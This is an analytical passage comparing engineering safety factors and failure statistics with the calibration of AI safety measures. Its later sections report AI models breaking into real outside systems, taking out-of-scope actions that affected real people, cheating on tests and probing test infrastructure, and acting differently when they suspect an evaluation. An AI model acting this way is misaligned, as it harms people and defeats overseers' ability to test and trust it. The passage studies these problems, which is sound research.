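European law already requires manufacturers to have the performance of many construction products assessed, which removes some substandard material before anyone builds with it. To catch design errors, Ren and colleagues recommend that experienced engineers review a design before construction starts, especially for omissions, the most common kind of error. A reviewer can notice a missing load, to which no factor would have been applied. Software can automate some of this work, but it can also produce so much detail that even an experienced reviewer struggles to find a mistake.

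Failure investigations reveal some of the errors that these checks miss. Engineers in France built more than 200 cable bridges within a few years of 1830. The collapse of the Basse-Chaîne bridge in 1850, which killed over 200 people, ended the boom. Several steel box girder bridges collapsed around 1970 after a similar period of enthusiasm. More recently, Norway closed 14 wooden bridges as a precaution after one at Tretten collapsed. In Proske's view, each new technology brings hazards that existing rules do not cover, so success with older structures is a poor guide to the new technology's safety.

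Investigators learn less from a failure if they stop once they have found someone to blame. Ren and colleagues argue that inquiries often end at "human error", when investigators should also ask why the error seemed reasonable at the time and why nobody caught it. The Eindhoven inquiry also found a culture of blame in Dutch construction and a reluctance to learn from incidents.

Teichgräber describes how Britain lowered its safety factor for reinforcing steel during a wartime shortage. The factor had been 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, the British Standards Institution reduced it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers judged the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

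New measurements can also change the design loads. After floods in 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2013, engineers proposed raising the design flow for the river Elbe from 4,000 to 4,545 cubic metres per second. The original value came from a record too short to include enough extreme floods.

A code can be well calibrated even when most existing buildings do not meet it. Revisions mostly affect new structures, because owners may generally keep using a building that was legal when it was built. Swiss earthquake design has met current standards only since 2003, and Proske estimates that just 15 per cent of the country's 2.5 million structures meet them. Strengthening the rest would cost tens of billions of euros or more.

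Bridges and dams have become safer over the long run. Proske's extrapolations suggest that the collapse rate falls by a factor of about 5 per century for bridges and 11 for dams. Lack of knowledge caused more than half of the pre-1900 bridge failures in one survey and causes almost none today. Better codes probably contributed, but so did maintenance and training. Road bridges in Italy, for example, collapse under traffic more often than those in other European countries, and Proske suspects poor maintenance because differences in the standards cannot explain the difference in collapses.

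### Comparing designs and predicting collapses

Many structural engineers reject any comparison between notional failure probabilities and real collapses. They argue that these probabilities are meant for treating designs consistently, not for forecasting. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Reliability*, part of its model code, supports this use by requiring engineers to calculate with standardised types of distribution. They may choose another type only in special situations, after testing it on representative data. Two engineers who follow this rule should get similar probabilities for the same beam, even if neither is the true failure rate.

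This is a good defence of using the probabilities to compare similar designs. If two steel beams carry the same kinds of load, an error in the tail of an assumed distribution affects both in much the same way, and the beam with the higher reliability index very probably has more margin. The defence is weaker for designs with different sources of uncertainty. In the beam example, changing the load distribution from normal to Gumbel made the calculated probability of failure about ten times as high, while changing the strength distribution to lognormal lowered it. Whether a roof with unpredictable snow loads appears safer than a wall with unpredictable strength could therefore depend on the conventional choice of distributions. Code writers make such comparisons whenever they calibrate one set of load factors for several materials.

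JCSS also allows numerical error to raise the calculated reliability index by up to 5 per cent of the target. At a target of 3.8, the correct value could be as low as 3.61, which means twice the failure probability.

The stronger objection is that people do use notional probabilities as forecasts. For example, engineers combine them with real costs to find the design that is cheapest over a bridge's lifetime. *Correction of collapse probability of bridges* points out that the failure probability is the only quantity in this calculation that researchers say has no connection with observation. If the probability is ten times too low, the calculation will lead to a design with too little strength.

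The paper proposes multiplying the calculated probability by correction factors based on collapse statistics for the bridge's material, type and structural system. This would make the average forecast for a class of bridges more realistic, though it cannot identify the particular bridge in which someone left out the reinforcement. Later collapses could show whether the average forecast was right.

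## Whether tuned constants in AI could be calibrated in the same way

SafeOpt and the European building codes guard against uncertainty in the same way, by subtracting some number of standard deviations from an average. SafeOpt's cautious lower limit for a setting and an engineer's design strength for a beam are

$$\mu(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mu_R - 0.8\,\beta\,\sigma_R$$

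where β is the reliability index and 0.8 is the sensitivity factor for strength. With the European target of 3.8, the engineer subtracts 3.04 standard deviations. The factor of 0.8 reflects the fact that the load has a margin of its own. SafeOpt compares a score with a fixed threshold, so its multiplier must supply the whole margin, and matching the European target would take a multiplier of 3.8. Most programs use 2, 3 or 4.

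The numbers are similar but have different origins. Engineers measured the scatter of real steel and concrete and fitted their factors to a target. SafeOpt's σ depends on a kernel that the user picked, and its multiplier is mostly a matter of habit. Fitting the multiplier the way engineers fit theirs looks feasible for a drone, but most of what calibration needs is missing for a language model.

### Calibrating SafeOpt's multiplier

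Suppose a drone manufacturer wants one multiplier for all its customers. It could measure how its drones vary in weight, thrust and sensor noise, then simulate several thousand drones with the same variation. It would run SafeOpt on each one with multipliers of 2, 2.5, 3 and so on, record whether any trial was unsafe, and choose the smallest multiplier that keeps the share of unsafe runs below a target. This tuning would end before a real drone takes off, so it avoids the objection in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that SafeOpt allows no tuning phase.

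The manufacturer would have to calibrate the multiplier on full runs of SafeOpt, because SafeOpt chooses its own measurements. In tests by Fiedler and colleagues, a multiplier of 2 failed far more often on randomly chosen data than in SafeOpt runs, so calibrating on random data would have given a needlessly large multiplier.

Those tests could almost serve as a calibration already. If the target were an average of 5 per cent unsafe runs, a multiplier of 2 would pass with about 4 per cent, even though 29 per cent of its runs were unsafe on the worst function. Building codes are uneven too. The weakest design that Köhler and colleagues checked had an index of 2.4, which means a failure probability more than 100 times the target but still below 1 per cent in 50 years.

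More runs on the same functions would not make the calibration much more trustworthy. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt a million times in all, but on only 100 functions. Even if none of the 100 had caused trouble, up to about 3 per cent of all such functions might still do so.

The failure rates also depend on the choice of population. Fiedler and colleagues built each function by adding up standard components with random weights, and a method that produced sharper peaks would have given different rates. The American engineers faced a similar choice when they estimated how common each combination of loads was.

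A calibrated multiplier would cover the next drone from the same factory, with the same kernel, sensors, safety threshold and number of trials. It would not cover a drone with a cracked rotor unless the simulation included cracked rotors. It would also give a weaker guarantee than SafeOpt's theorem, because it would limit only the average risk over many functions. However, the manufacturer could compare the assumptions behind it with real drones.

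### Failures, populations and stable conditions

Calibration requires counting failures. Crashes are easy to count, but misbehaviour by a language model can be hard to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

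The first search gives a rate of 1 in 47,000. The last gives 1 in 120 million because it was wider and included huge numbers of transcripts unrelated to security testing. A calibration would need the rate among runs in which the model could reach outside systems.

Calibration also needs many similar cases that fail independently. Steel beams from different mills have different flaws, but copies of one language model all share the same flaws, so even a million copies count as a single specimen for questions about the model itself. If 20 separately trained models all behaved well, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 14 per cent of such models behave badly.

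Engineers avoided counting rare failures by measuring ordinary variation and extrapolating from it. The same approach could work for a drone, because each flight shows how close the drone came to an obstacle. But most tests of language models record only whether the model passed, not how close it came to failing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished levels of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

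Conditions must also stay much the same after calibration. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Companies also build products on models they don't own, which the owner may update without notice. This is as if a steel supplier could change the alloy in beams a builder had already installed.

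### Systems that search for errors in their own safety rule

Partial safety factors work partly because loads do not respond to an engineer's mistakes. The crowd on a floor doesn't grow because someone overestimated the strength of the beams. But an optimizing program favours options whose estimated value is too high, so errors in the estimates affect what it chooses.

Suppose a program evaluates settings that are all just barely unsafe. Its estimate of each setting's score has an independent, normally distributed error. A safety rule approves a setting if the estimate minus some multiple of the error's standard deviation is at least 0. The table shows how often the rule approves at least one setting.

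| Multiplier | One setting | 10 settings | 1,000 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 21% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 74% |
| 3.8 | 0.007% | 0.07% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.03% |

With 1,000 beams that each have an index of 3.8, there would also be about a 7 per cent chance that one fails. But the other 999 would still hold, so the failure rate per beam would be 7 in 100,000. The program tries only settings that the rule approves, so it makes an unsafe choice in 7 per cent of its searches.

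If the designer knew that the program would consider 1,000 settings, a multiplier of about 5.3 would bring the risk back to 7 in 100,000. A neural network trained by gradient steps has no fixed list of settings to count, and it follows the slope of the estimate, which can lead it straight to the estimate's errors. A Bayesian model with exactly the right prior would avoid this problem, because its probabilities stay correct however a program uses the data to choose. But a kernel picked by hand is very unlikely to give exactly the right prior.

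Structural design has a mild version of this problem. Engineers trying to save material tend to end up with designs for which the code's formula is too permissive.

SafeOpt can be calibrated even though it searches, because its search method is fixed. Simulated runs therefore already include the errors it tends to find. But more training changes how an AI agent searches, so a constant fitted to one version may fail for the next.

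Some models also look for weaknesses in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a security task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI counts cheating with an automated monitor, and treats its totals as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts.

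### How many trials a low failure rate requires

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If n trials produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. Showing that a rate meets the European building target of 7 in 100,000 would take about 41,000 failure-free trials.

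The trials must be independent. If a tester writes 30,000 prompts from 300 templates, and the model treats all prompts from one template alike, there are only 300 independent trials. They support a rate below 1 in 100.

Small tests leave wide uncertainty even about common failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI security test, and that some of these actions affected real people. That is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 35 per cent. The rate applies only to the test's conditions, in which the model had internet access and ran without its usual security safeguards.

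Safety benchmarks often leave out this uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that they typically give a single figure without a confidence interval, and that some call it the "probability" of unsafe behaviour. They recommend calling it an observed frequency and weighting it by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones, but hateful requests are nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. After weighting, the model would fail to refuse about 1 self-harm request and 7 hateful ones per 100,000 queries. These weighted rates are closer to what a calibration needs, but they assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, and a missed refusal doesn't always cause harm.

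### Models that recognize tests

Language models may behave differently when they suspect a test, as they now often do, whereas a concrete sample is as strong in a laboratory press as it is in a building. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

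In the worst case, a model's suspicion that it is being tested could ruin the statistics. Suppose a model passes 30,000 trials, but in 96 per cent of them it considers that it might be in a test, and it always behaves well when it does. Only the other 1,200 trials are evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. They support a failure rate below 1 in 400, whereas counting all 30,000 would have suggested one below 1 in 10,000.

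The effect on behaviour is less clear. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

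*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports a gap in the other direction. All six models it compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them the opposite way from a true one. This effect may partly explain the Fable result, since the added line also hinted at the purpose of the test.

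Engineers can correct for a steady bias, as the American team did when it assumed that steel beams were 7 per cent stronger than their code value. A bias that changes direction with the model and the wording of the prompt is much harder to correct, and developers publish little about its size. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether those choices were better or worse.

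In AISI's investigation of the Mythos 5 incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour in a test as important evidence of failure, even if the model believed that nobody was real. Even under that rule, a passed test may show only that the model recognized the test.

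Developers can also watch real use, where there is no test for a model to recognize. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests. This resembles counting collapses and has the same drawback, since some failures will have done harm before developers detect them.

### Privacy auditing as a precedent

One branch of machine learning already compares a promised limit with measured failures. *Differential privacy* limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's record. For any outcome of training, it requires that

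$$P(\text{outcome with the record}) \leq e^{\text{privacy limit}} \times P(\text{outcome without it})$$

apart from a very small allowance. With a privacy limit of 1, including someone's record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely.

The standard training method, DP-SGD, caps each record's influence on an update and adds random noise. Its usual proof also relies on random sampling, in which each record has the same small chance of entering each batch, independently of the others. With 100 batches and a 1 in 100 chance of entering each, a record has a 37 per cent chance of missing all of them, which helps to hide whether it was in the data. Many programs instead shuffle the records and go through them in order because this is faster and simpler, but then every record appears exactly once in each pass.

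Developers nevertheless often report the privacy limit calculated for random sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two ways of choosing batches can give substantially different privacy. Reporting that limit for a program that chooses batches the other way is a relaxation like those in TRPO and SafeOpt, but here researchers can measure its effect by attacking the program.

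An auditor might train 1,000 models with a certain record and 1,000 without it, then try to tell whether each model was trained on the record. Suppose the auditor guesses that it was for 300 models in the first group and 50 in the second. The first number is six times the second, well above the 2.7 times that a privacy limit of 1 allows, so the program does not meet that limit. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) used audits of this kind and found that claims about models trained with shuffling overstated their privacy by up to four times. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used an audit to show that one published program did not meet its stated limit.

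Auditing deals with the problem of search by making the search part of the measurement, since the attacker deliberately looks for the weakest point. But it can only prove that a limit is too low, because a better attack might succeed where one has failed. The number of trials also restricts how large a leak an audit can demonstrate. Even if a perfect attack raises no false alarms in 1,000 models, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, so the audit could not demonstrate a leak greater than about 5.8 on the scale of the privacy limit.

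Safety testers could use the same method where a guarantee is equally precise. SafeOpt's theorem bounds the probability of failure for every function whose norm is below a given limit, so an auditor could search among these functions for the one on which a fixed multiplier fails most often. Few guarantees about language models are specific enough to audit this way.

### The debate over numerical safety claims

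Researchers disagree about how much AI safety should rely on numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to prove limits on harm within an explicit model of the world. Someone would then have to calibrate the world model instead of the AI system, by measuring the model's error rate. A world model is easier to test in one respect, because there is no reason to expect it to behave differently during a test. But an AI system that optimizes its plans inside the model will tend to find the places where the model is wrong.

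Supporters of *safety cases* rely less on numbers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them, and Lee and colleagues want to adapt them to AI, partly with a reusable pattern for decisions based on risk thresholds. They observe that people often argue about AI risk by comparison, claiming that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Structural engineers reasoned similarly when they took reliability targets from older codes. But they had decades of experience with buildings that followed those codes, whereas many of the people and programs that AI replaces were never formally certified.

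According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to include safety margins, which are similar to safety factors, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Without calibration data, developers can set the size of these margins only by judgement, as engineers did with the factor of 5/3 for steel.

System-safety researchers object that a model's failure rate doesn't measure safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that reliability is a property of a component, while safety is a property of the whole system of people, software and organisations around it. A highly reliable facial recognition program can do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. An unreliable weather forecast doesn't necessarily endanger an aircraft, because airlines update forecasts with live measurements and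 pilots train for sudden changes.

The record of collapses supports much of this argument, since most structural failures come from human errors that partial safety factors were never meant to cover. But failure rates are still useful. Pilots can cope with bad forecasts only if dangerous ones are rare enough, and someone has to count them to find out how rare they are. Dobbe also suggests that many safety-critical jobs should go to simpler systems instead of general-purpose AI. Calibration is another reason to do this, since a manufacturer can simulate thousands of drone controllers and count the crashes, but has no comparable way to test an agent that can take on almost any task.
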